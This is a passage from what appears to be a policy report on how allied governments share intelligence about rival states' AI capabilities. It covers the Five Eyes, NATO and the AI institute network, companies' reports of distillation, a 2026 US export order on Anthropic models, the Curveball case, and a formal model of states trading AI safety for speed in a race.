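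The analysts then remove details that could expose the source. American agencies often write a report in two versions separated by a "tear line". The version above the line might include the engineer's name and the messaging service. British readers see only the version below it, and learn only that a certain laboratory has an unreleased, high-scoring model and expects to give it to the military. They may not be able to tell whether the engineer was copying a figure from a test log or boasting to a friend.

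This loss of detail is probably worse for AI than for most weapons. "Forty launchers" means much the same with or without the source, but an AI model's score means little unless the reader knows the test. If only a few people at the laboratory use that test, naming it could expose the engineer, so the NSA may have to leave it out.

Britain receives the report under originator control, the rule that a state may not pass on shared intelligence without the supplying state's consent. British officials would have to ask the NSA before giving the report to Germany or describing it to a British bank. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident whom the United States had held at Guantánamo Bay. The foreign secretary had resisted, arguing that the United States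 might share less in future. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

British analysts next write their own assessment, comparing the report with tests of the laboratory's public models and anything their own agencies have collected. They have to avoid counting the same engineer as two sources, since Canada may have received the same intercept and used it in a Canadian assessment. They also have to take care with ordinary words, because "likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75% in British assessments and 55–80% in American ones.

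The minister may get a single paragraph. By Grabo's standard, the warning has arrived once the minister understands it, but the minister may not be able to use it yet. Telling power companies to repair one particular program could reveal to China that someone had read the message. British officials therefore ask the NSA for permission to act on the intelligence, which they call "action-on" permission, and the NSA can agree, refuse or suggest a vaguer instruction.

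### The main channels

The Five Eyes partnership is the most natural route for sharing the intercept. It grew out of a signals intelligence agreement that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the next ten years. The agreement covers intercepted communications and the work of decoding and translating them, all of which the parties share unless they agree on an exception. The five countries exchange assessments, defence intelligence and cyber warnings through other arrangements that developed around it.

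NATO is better suited to sharing finished assessments. It has some surveillance drones and radar aircraft of its own, but depends on its members for most intelligence, and each member decides what to contribute. Staff in Brussels combine the contributions into assessments for the whole alliance. A government that gives NATO a secret has to expect officials from 32 countries to read it, so it has good reason to share its conclusion but not its source. It would be easier to share a general warning that Russian drones need less human control than evidence about one unreleased Chinese model.

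Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States mainly use AUKUS, the defence pact they announced in 2021, to share their own technology. The pact covers nuclear-powered submarines, AI, undersea systems and other advanced equipment. In 2023 the three governments said they would use common AI algorithms on their P-8A patrol aircraft to process data from each other's sonar buoys. This work helps them estimate China's abilities, even though it isn't intelligence about China. Engineers who have seen how well AI detects submarines in their own trials can better judge a report that a rival can do the same.

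Two governments can also make a separate deal, sometimes to share more than a large group would accept. According to a memorandum Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA gave raw intercepts to Israel, which is outside the Five Eyes. More often, allies sign a general agreement to protect each other's secrets and then decide case by case what to send.

Agencies use public joint advisories to reach people who have no security clearance. In May 2023 the cyber agencies of all the Five Eyes countries blamed China for intrusions into American infrastructure by a group called Volt Typhoon, and described its techniques in enough detail for companies to search for them. The agencies issuing such an advisory have to agree on every line and clear it for release knowing that the rival will read it, so it contains little raw intelligence.

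The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed in June that the State Department hold monthly meetings with a core group of allies to share information on China's AI and coordinate their responses. It also proposed that the Commerce Department publish an assessment twice a year and that the Energy Department run classified adversarial tests of advanced Chinese systems. AI models improve quickly, so monthly meetings would suit the subject better than the yearly report in the Senate bill.

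A partner also has to find the right American office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies that could contribute on frontier AI, from CAISI and the NSA to the Treasury, and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. The people who know most about testing often have little authority, and the officials who could act can't test a frontier model themselves. The paper is about talks with China, but a British official who wants an American judgment on a Chinese model would have the same problem.

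### What AI institutes share

Partners can share test results through a separate channel, the government institutes that evaluate AI models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes. At its first meeting, the members promised to share research, the results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate".

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what information the two institutes that deal most closely with frontier companies should share. (The American one has since become CAISI.) She asks whether the material could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security. If the answer to both is no, she recommends that the institute share it with the whole network of institutes. If either answer is clearly yes, the institute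 should withhold the material for now, and it should decide less certain cases individually.

| Thurnherr's advice | Material |
|---|---|
| Share with the network by default | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, results that the institute shares after a model's release, forecasts of capabilities, early research |
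| Keep out of the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally | Results before a model's release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of break-ins at AI companies |

It is hard to decide whether test methods are safe to share. Testers find out whether a model can do something dangerous by trying to draw the ability out of it, and an attacker could use the same techniques. Competitors can also learn from a leaked result which line of research is worth pursuing. Thurnherr also worries that if institutes cooperate too much and all adopt the same methods, they may all make the same mistakes.

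The same test result moves from the bottom row to the middle one when the company releases the model. This timing makes sense for protecting companies but not for warning, because a partner gains most from learning about a capability before anyone can use it.

Thurnherr writes mainly about models from the institutes' own countries. Much of the problem disappears with a rival's model. CAISI has no working relationship with Zhipu to protect, and if the weights are public, China would learn little from a leaked score that it couldn't measure itself. This probably made it easier for CAISI and its British counterpart to publish their joint results on Kimi K3 in July 2026. The institutes would still want to protect methods that they also use on unreleased American models.

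American testing is also becoming more secret. An executive order of June 2026 told three departments to develop a classified process for measuring AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to frontier models, according to a congressional speech in Tech Policy Press. CAISI can share the results of open tests with network members such as Kenya and Singapore, but a classified score would need the same release decision as an intercepted communication. The order could therefore give Five Eyes partners better information while the rest of the network gets less.

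### What companies pass on

AI companies see distillation and misuse of their models before governments do, because they hold the account records. They can tell a government which accounts sent suspicious prompts, how the users paid and which networks they connected from. Unlike the NSA, a company can tell several governments at once, or publish what it found, without asking another state for permission. Customer privacy and commercial secrecy still limit what it discloses.

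The 2026 warnings about Chinese distillation began with American AI companies. OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 12 February, the same day Google published a report, and Anthropic published its own on 23 February, according to the notes to congressional testimony by Mahmood (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the firms that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed. In April a White House memo told federal departments to share intelligence on distillation attempts with American developers. The Next Web noted that the memo was a non-binding policy statement and carried no sanctions.

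The three-agency advisory on distillation followed on 8 September, almost seven months after OpenAI's letter. At METR's rate, the length of task that the best models could handle would have nearly quadrupled in that time. The agencies may have passed warnings privately much sooner, but a foreign company or a small American one would have had to rely on what was public. By the time of the advisory, the list had grown to six companies, with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai added, and the agencies dated the activity back to at least late 2024, as MeriTalk reported. All three agencies were American, and no allied government was named as a co-author.

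Each company sees only its own customers. A Chinese developer that loses its accounts with one American company can open new ones with another, and its requests can look like ordinary business. An expert O'Brien interviewed for the Associated Press thought companies could more easily separate distillation from the huge volume of legitimate requests if they shared information, and that the federal government could help coordinate this.

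Competition law discourages AI companies from sharing intelligence with each other. Companies that discuss their customers with competitors risk an accusation of collusion, and Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let technical staff simply contact their counterparts at other companies. Small start-ups have less money for legal reviews. The companies have a forum for sharing, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all asked the government to act on the antitrust problem, which suggests they don't consider the forum sufficient.

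In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an information-sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC, in which companies would report threats to one another and to the government. Other industries, such as banking, have had similar centres for years. In February 2026 a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said there was no timeline for setting up the AI-ISAC, according to FDD (2026), another Washington think tank.

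Companies may also hold back for commercial reasons. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. She recommended sharing threat intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse, because these measures also work against threats other than distillation. Thurnherr describes the opposite danger, that a company will share less with an institute that has spread its secrets too widely. This is serious where cooperation is voluntary, because the institute may not know what to ask for.

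### What the House report recommends

The joint report that two House committees published on 20 November 2026 makes 12 recommendations, several of which would change how information is shared within the United States. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees want stronger arrangements for sharing cyber threat information and a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats. CISA would coordinate reports of cyber incidents involving AI, and an independent board would investigate the serious ones. The committees also want the government to get better at finding weaknesses in foreign models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds that this would mean evaluating Chinese models systematically.

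Congress has not passed any of this, but a related bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could establish what caused an attack and suggest remedies, but it could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. Companies would therefore have less reason to fear telling it the truth. Because the board would start work only after an attack, it could not warn of that attack, though it could improve later warnings.

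The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner spend about five pages of their recommendations on threat information and defences, but only about one on durable rules and work with allies combined. Their main proposal for allies is common standards, which would help two governments describe a Chinese model in the same terms but would not commit them to telling each other what the Chinese military does with it.

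### What the Five Eyes governments announced in 2026

Five Eyes governments issued three notable public texts on AI between June and October. None contains the word "military".

| Text | Who issued it | What it covers on AI | Rival states' military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement, 22 June | Six heads of cyber security agencies | How businesses should prepare for faster and more complex attacks | Nothing |
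| Five Country Ministerial communiqué, 28 August | Home affairs, interior and security ministers | Access to frontier models, models that may need more scrutiny, lessons from exercises | Nothing |
| UK-Canada partnership, 13 October | The two governments | Standards, sensitive reporting, exchanges on capabilities and testing | No mention, though exchanges on capabilities could include it |

The June text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), advises company boards to patch software faster, replace systems that no longer receive updates, limit access to important systems and rehearse for a break-in. The signatories write that "adversaries" already use AI, but they name none and disclose nothing about what they know of Chinese models. They call their partnership "deep and transparent" and the sharing of cyber threat information critical, but announce no new arrangement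 for it.

The Five Country ministers met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August, and the UK government published its *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026) two days later. AI was one of five priorities, though it was not among the main topics in the UK government's summary of the previous year's meeting, *Five Country Ministerial 2025* (2025). The full text, in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has only three paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers agreed to work with industry on timely access to frontier models, discussed which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, and exchanged lessons from national exercises. Elsewhere in the text, they warned that AI is amplifying hostile acts by states they did not name, such as cyberattacks and the repression of exiles. The focus is on domestic security, which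 is these ministers' responsibility.

The October agreement comes closest to capability intelligence. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments promise to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and their AI institutes will continue to cooperate. An analyst in Ottawa could receive a secret report on a laboratory through Five Eyes channels, and British test results for its public models through the exchanges or the institutes. The governments have promised only to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges. They don't explain what counts as sensitive reporting, or how soon one side should tell the other about a discovery.

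The three public texts are about cyber risk and the security of AI in general, and none expressly concerns rival armed forces. This is weak evidence about what the five countries exchange in secret. Defence intelligence staffs, rather than home affairs ministers or heads of cyber defence, would normally handle a report on a Chinese drone swarm, and they have no reason to announce it.

### Arrangements in Europe and Asia

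The EU has an intelligence centre, INTCEN, but no equivalent of the Five Eyes. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and INTCEN depends on what national services choose to send. It writes assessments for EU officials, so it works more like NATO than like the exchange of intercepts between London and Washington. The EU also belongs to the network of AI institutes, where it can separately get testing methods and some results.

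In Asia, the closest model is the sharing of missile data between Japan, South Korea and the United States. Under a 2014 arrangement, Tokyo and Seoul exchanged secrets about North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes through Washington. They signed a direct agreement in 2016, and since December 2023 all three countries have shared missile warnings in real time. The system is fragile. During a dispute with Japan in 2019, South Korea announced that it would leave the direct agreement, and it suspended that decision only shortly before it took effect. The system would also be hard to copy for AI, because three governments could test the same model and get different answers, while radar operators can agree on where a missile is. Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to the network of AI institutes, where they can at least work on common testing methods.

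Larger forums handle AI policy in more general terms. The UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) includes commitments on AI safety and protecting children online. China chaired a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in Chengdu in July, and the joint statement published by APEC (2026) covers topics such as connectivity, economic growth and digital skills. The United States, China and Russia are all members of APEC, which makes it unsuitable for sharing intelligence about any of the three.

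China and Russia have exchanged sensitive military technology before. In 2015 they signed an information security agreement that provides for sharing information about threats. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a system to warn of missile attack, and at the end of 2024 he ordered his government and the state-controlled bank Sberbank to develop cooperation with China on AI. These are agreements to build and protect technology, and they don't establish that the two countries pool intelligence on American AI. If they did, China could share what its developers learn from studying American models closely, and Russia could share captured Western equipment and years of data from fighting Ukrainian drones.

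## The case for and against sharing with partners

Sharing intelligence on rivals' capabilities helps a state when its partners know something it doesn't, or when it and its partners would otherwise act in conflicting ways. The state is worse off if sharing exposes a source or makes one mistaken report look like several independent ones. Governments publish little about the intelligence they share on AI, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, mainly Iraq's weapons and nuclear inspections.

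### What a partner can add

Even the largest intelligence service ignores most of the world most of the time. The Cipher Brief's *Why the U.S. Cannot Afford to Lose Intelligence Partners* explains that each country sets its priorities by the threats it faces, so partners who share intelligence can keep their focus without missing trends elsewhere. One partner's share can be very large. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* reports that Colombia supplied about 85% of the actionable intelligence used by a US counter-drug task force between January 2024 and June 2025. But US officials thought losing Britain's contribution in the same region would do little harm.

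No American ally is as well placed to watch Chinese AI as Colombia is to watch cocaine routes. Washington can download the same open-weight models and buy the same satellite images as its partners. Allies probably have more to add on the supply chain. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in it, from designing chips to making the lithography machines that print the circuits. Their companies and customs officers may see orders that never appear in American records. The mismatch that suggested large-scale chip smuggling, for example, could be found only by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade figures.

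### When two estimates are better than one

A partner that has collected nothing new can still check the work. Suppose American and British analysts each estimate how many months China's best unreleased model trails the best American one. The estimates are equally good, with a standard error σ of 6 months, so about two thirds of such estimates fall within 6 months of the truth. Averaging them helps only as far as their errors differ. If ρ is the correlation between the errors (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, is

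σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two partners' estimates reduces error less when their errors are correlated. If each error has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their sum has a variance of σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², and halving the sum divides its variance by four. With a standard error of 6 months for each estimate, the average has a variance of 18 and a standard error of 4.2 months if the errors are independent. If they correlate at 0.8, the variance is 32.4 and the standard error is 5.7 months. For *n* partners, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*.

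| Correlation between errors | Standard error, two partners | Standard error, five partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 0.3 | 4.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 0.5 | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 0.8 | 5.7 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

If the errors in their estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the Five Eyes together would do little better than one country alone. A less precise estimate can improve the combined estimate more if its errors are independent. If the British estimate had a standard error of 9 months but its errors were unrelated to the American ones, the best weighted average of the two would have a standard error of 5.0 months. A small service with its own source in a Chinese laboratory may therefore add more than a large one that reanalyses American reports.

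Analysts who wrongly assume the estimates are independent will also be too confident. They would put the 95% range at about 8.3 months either side of the average, but with a correlation of 0.8 it is about 11.2 months. Nobody can measure the correlation between a handful of secret estimates, so analysts have to trace where each one came from.

Different governments' estimates of Chinese AI share many sources and methods. Governments can test the same open-weight files with the same software and read the same Epoch AI figures on chips. Sharing testing software such as Britain's Inspect platform, as Thurnherr recommends, helps small institutes contribute sooner, but it also raises ρ. According to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the network of institutes agreed in February 2026 on principles that include reproducibility. Repeating a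 partner's test can catch a badly configured model, but it usually takes a second test of a different design to show that the first measures the wrong skill.

### Curveball

In the late 1990s American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In a joint estimate in October 2002, they concluded that it had them, and that its programme was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War of 1991. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. According to extracts from its 2005 report, published on the website 911plus, reports of mobile production units had helped to raise the assessment. Those reports came mainly from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball.

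Curveball appeared in a German refugee centre in 1999 and brought himself to the attention of German intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* recounts that the Germans gave him two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. The Germans passed the results to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which listed him as a "blue" source, meaning its officers could not interview him. German officials later told the newspaper that his information was often vague, mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm, and that they had made this clear.

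Other evidence seemed to support Curveball. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, introduced the DIA to a man who reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, according to the commission as quoted by 911plus. The agencies still failed to keep his reporting out of their finished assessments, according to the commission's findings on OnTheIssues. British assessments also drew on Curveball, whose reports had reached London through a partner service, so the agreement between London and Washington about the mobile laboratories rested largely on the same source.

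The DIA's human intelligence branch never tried to validate Curveball's reporting, which the commission called a major failure. CIA officers who dealt with the German service began expressing serious doubts in late 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that one of them remembered James Pavitt, the head of operations, saying that analysts should make such judgments. Another officer described phoning the CIA's director, George Tenet, around midnight to warn him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, said they didn't recall any such warnings, and McLaughlin wrote that he would never have let Powell use the material if he had known. Pavitt knew there were problems with Curveball, but not that he was the dominant source on biological weapons.

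The commission, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, concluded that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's suspected weapons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story. His story was not the only cause of the error, because Iraq's failure to account for its old stockpiles had already made analysts suspicious.

Opponents of sharing can fairly cite the Curveball case, since a false story spread from one country to two others and became more convincing as it did. But the case also supports sharing more. The Germans shared Curveball's claims much more freely than they shared access to him. If they had let American officers question him at length, the Americans might have formed the same low opinion of him.

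An engineer who exaggerates a Chinese model's test score could mislead several governments in the same way. Partners could avoid counting him as two sources by giving each source a common reference number in place of a name. The number would still reveal a little about the source, but probably less than the details that agencies already remove.

### Agreeing before a crisis

Partners who have exchanged estimates in advance should need less time to agree in an emergency. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI will make this more important, because faster combat leaves leaders less time to negotiate and rivals can use AI to spread distrust among allies. Governments with different estimates of an enemy's drones may not be able to reconcile them within a few hours.

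Sharing intelligence doesn't guarantee that partners will reach the same conclusion, however. American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 didn't persuade France or Germany. Partners need to be able to judge the evidence, which is hard when a report leaves out its source.

Export controls are a more practical reason to share. The German Marshall Fund argues that controls on frontier AI won't work without the allies that make essential parts of the supply chain. It considers the existing international arrangements too slow because their many members decide by consensus. A Dutch or Korean minister who forbids a sale has to justify it to the company that loses the business, and will want evidence that the customer works for the Chinese military.

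That minister may reasonably suspect that Washington is exaggerating the threat to protect American companies. American officials can best answer this suspicion with evidence the ally can check, such as customs records or tests of a public model. Sharing intelligence for defence causes less argument, because a country that fixes a software flaw after a partner's warning is safer even if the partner overestimated the Chinese model that could exploit it.

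A partner that has seen only a small part of the evidence may also assume the worst and rush an untested system into service. A shared estimate could calm it, as satellite photographs in 1961 calmed the argument in Washington over Soviet missiles. But it can also spread alarm, as estimates of Iraq's weapons did in 2002. Partners tend to adopt the beliefs of whichever member supplies the most intelligence, so sharing prevents an overreaction only if that member is fairly calm and roughly right.

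### Sources, leaks and the disclosure dilemma

A government may be unable to show its partners that a claim is true without exposing how it knows. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied a version of this problem involving nuclear weapons. They argue that states often want to reveal that another state is breaking international rules, but hold back because disclosure could expose their sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse secret material and act on it without circulating it.

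The two political scientists collected new data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. It is hard to tell how much the protection contributed, because the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme after the Gulf War prompted reforms at the IAEA but also alarmed governments, which might have shared more anyway.

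States that supply intelligence to an organisation that is supposed to be impartial gain quiet influence over it, and the secrecy conflicts with the organisation's commitment to openness. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also sees risks for both the intelligence services and the organisations they help, but considers the sharing critical to verifying arms control agreements.

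A state may have reason to stay silent even when disclosure would not endanger its sources. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicity can weaken rules by showing how many states break them and how threatening the violations are, so enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. Announcing that a rival had fielded a powerful AI weapon might similarly persuade other states that they needed one. This risk is a reason to tell only a few partners in private, and a weaker reason to tell nobody.

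Partners have no equivalent of the IAEA for AI. As of February 2026, the network of AI institutes was still discussing what information its members should share. A small allied office could perhaps read raw reports and circulate only its conclusions, but it would lack one of the IAEA's main advantages, because its officials could not enter a Chinese AI laboratory. Nuclear inspectors who receive a tip can sometimes visit the site and find their own evidence, so no one has to reveal the original intelligence.

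Every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each government holding a secret had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five governments and more than 25% with NATO's 32 members. A single careless member could matter more than the number of members, though. In 2023 a 21-year-old American airman, Jack Teixeira, posted classified documents online, some of them about American allies. The Cipher Brief reports that partners now worry about their intelligence leaking from the United States to adversaries, by accident or for political reasons.

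### Companies and allied competitors

AI companies also complicate sharing, because they own many of the secrets that allied testers would like to exchange. Thurnherr's tiers would keep the most sensitive of these out of the network of AI institutes. She favours sharing the rest more widely because it would keep scarce staff from duplicating work and spare companies conflicting national demands. Agreed standards would also give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

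She warns of lock-in as well as the loss of companies' goodwill. Once several partners have adopted a strategy, the institute that devised it will find it harder to correct. She also expects her tiers to need frequent revision. For example, losing a company's goodwill would matter less if governments gained the power to compel companies to hand over information.

Allies are also commercial competitors. Europe has its own AI developers, such as France's Mistral, and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes plans by BAE Systems and other firms to help design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. An American company whose unreleased test results went to the British government could fairly ask who else would read them. Separating the testers from the officials who fund domestic AI would partly answer this objection. But commercial secrecy is a poor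 reason to withhold intelligence on rival states.

### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 allies found they could lose access to an American model in an evening. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to repair their own systems. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had also just offered the EU access to Mythos 5.

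On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), writes that the Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from Americans online, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes the order as apparently the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

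The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. DW reported that the government was also worried about misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and elsewhere. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

The British government asked for an exemption from the ban, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quotes a source close to President Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the most capable models are now used in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. The EU negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could no longer restore the EU's access, according to The Next Web (2026). The ban was still in force on 22 June, when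 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies published their joint statement praising their partnership.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

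The order restricted access to a capability, and no public account suggests that it closed any intelligence channel. British officials could still receive an American report that a Chinese laboratory had a strong hacking model, but they couldn't use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to find and repair the flaws that the Chinese model might exploit. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that countries need in a shared crisis. The German Marshall Fund thinks the trust between European and American cyber specialists survived because they had run joint operations for years.

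A longer loss of access would also damage the intelligence. A tester can't say that a Chinese model is four months behind without an American model to compare it with. British testers would have to take scores for American models from CAISI or from the companies, so British errors would be more likely to match American ones. Britain might still publish its own estimate of the gap, but a minister who treated it as independent confirmation would repeat the Curveball mistake on a smaller scale.

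Access tightened again in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Britain's AISI did not get the model before its launch, although comparable American organisations did. This was reportedly the first time AISI had missed a major model, and Anthropic had not publicly explained why. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, so the omission may have been an isolated decision. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a worrying precedent and said AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. If he is right, keeping models from the British institute also deprives the United States of a strong independent check.

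An American official could answer that each foreign user gives a Chinese spy another way to reach the model. That is a serious argument for restricting access to weights or to a version without safeguards, but a much less convincing one for restricting a public model whose reported misuse people could reproduce with other models. RUSI expects the episode to encourage allies to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones, the best of which are Chinese.

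### Partners that limited what they shared

Politics can disrupt intelligence sharing. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) notes that the United States briefly suspended vital intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025, which shocked NATO allies. A year later, the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly without warning its allies in NATO, the Gulf or Asia.

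Partners have also withheld intelligence from Washington. In October 2025 the heads of both Dutch intelligence services said their services were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, quoted the military intelligence chief in a letter to the director of national intelligence: "Sometimes we don't share things anymore." His civilian counterpart said the services had to be alert to the politicisation of their intelligence and to human rights violations.

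The following month, *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but made clear it didn't want its intelligence used for the strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president ordered his security forces to suspend communications with American agencies altogether.

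None of these cases concerned AI, and the British and Canadian restrictions covered only one use. The Dutch decision is closer to intelligence on rival capabilities because it included Russia, a military rival. The public evidence doesn't show that partners now share less about Chinese AI. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to exchange more on AI with each other. But the evidence does suggest that a partner will consider what the United States might do with a report. For example, a government that told Washington where a Chinese laboratory kept its best model might want to know whether the Americans planned to sabotage it.

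The United States has also had trouble sharing intelligence within its own government. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that sharing with Congress and across federal agencies had slowed and sometimes stopped temporarily. According to Babel's summary of the report, the CIA stopped preparing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of 18 American agencies. Officials also said that some analysts avoided conclusions that contradicted the White House for fear of the consequences.

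Such pressure can spread to partners who depend on American intelligence and do not want to antagonize Washington. A British analyst who thinks Washington has exaggerated a Chinese capability may soften the disagreement to get a joint text approved. Dissenters can be wrong, as the French and Germans were in 2022 when they doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. Partners can keep the benefit of a second opinion if each writes down its own estimate, with reasons, before it sees the others'.

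## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

A state that learns its rival is far behind can slow down and test its systems properly without losing its lead, but if it learns the rival is close, it may rush testing to stay ahead. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how close the race is and how much a small lead is worth.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this problem mathematically. It extends an earlier model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which the better performer always wins.

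### Trading safety for speed

Two states race to be first to use a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a capability *x*, which depends on things like its wealth and military budget and stays fixed during the race. Each then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*.

The better performer is more likely to win, but luck also matters. State 1 beats state 2 with probability

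e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

The winner then uses the technology. It works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to both states. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η is the enmity between the two states. If η is 0.9, the loser gets only 0.1, barely more than it would get from a disaster.

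Capability and safety are measured in the same unit, which is the performance a state would gain by dropping all its safety work. If doing that work in full delayed a developer by ten months, a three-month lead would be a gap of 0.3 units.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare three information conditions. With public information, each state knows both capabilities. With private information, each knows only its own. With no information, neither state knows either capability. In all three, both states know that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ.

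### When both sides know the gap

The model is easiest to solve when *m* is so high that the better performer always wins. Suppose both states know that the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The laggard can overtake by cutting its safety to just below the leader's safety minus Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard's payoff from overtaking is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − η)*s*. The leader chooses the highest safety at which overtaking doesn't pay:

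*s* − Δ = (1 − η)*s*, so *s* = Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1.

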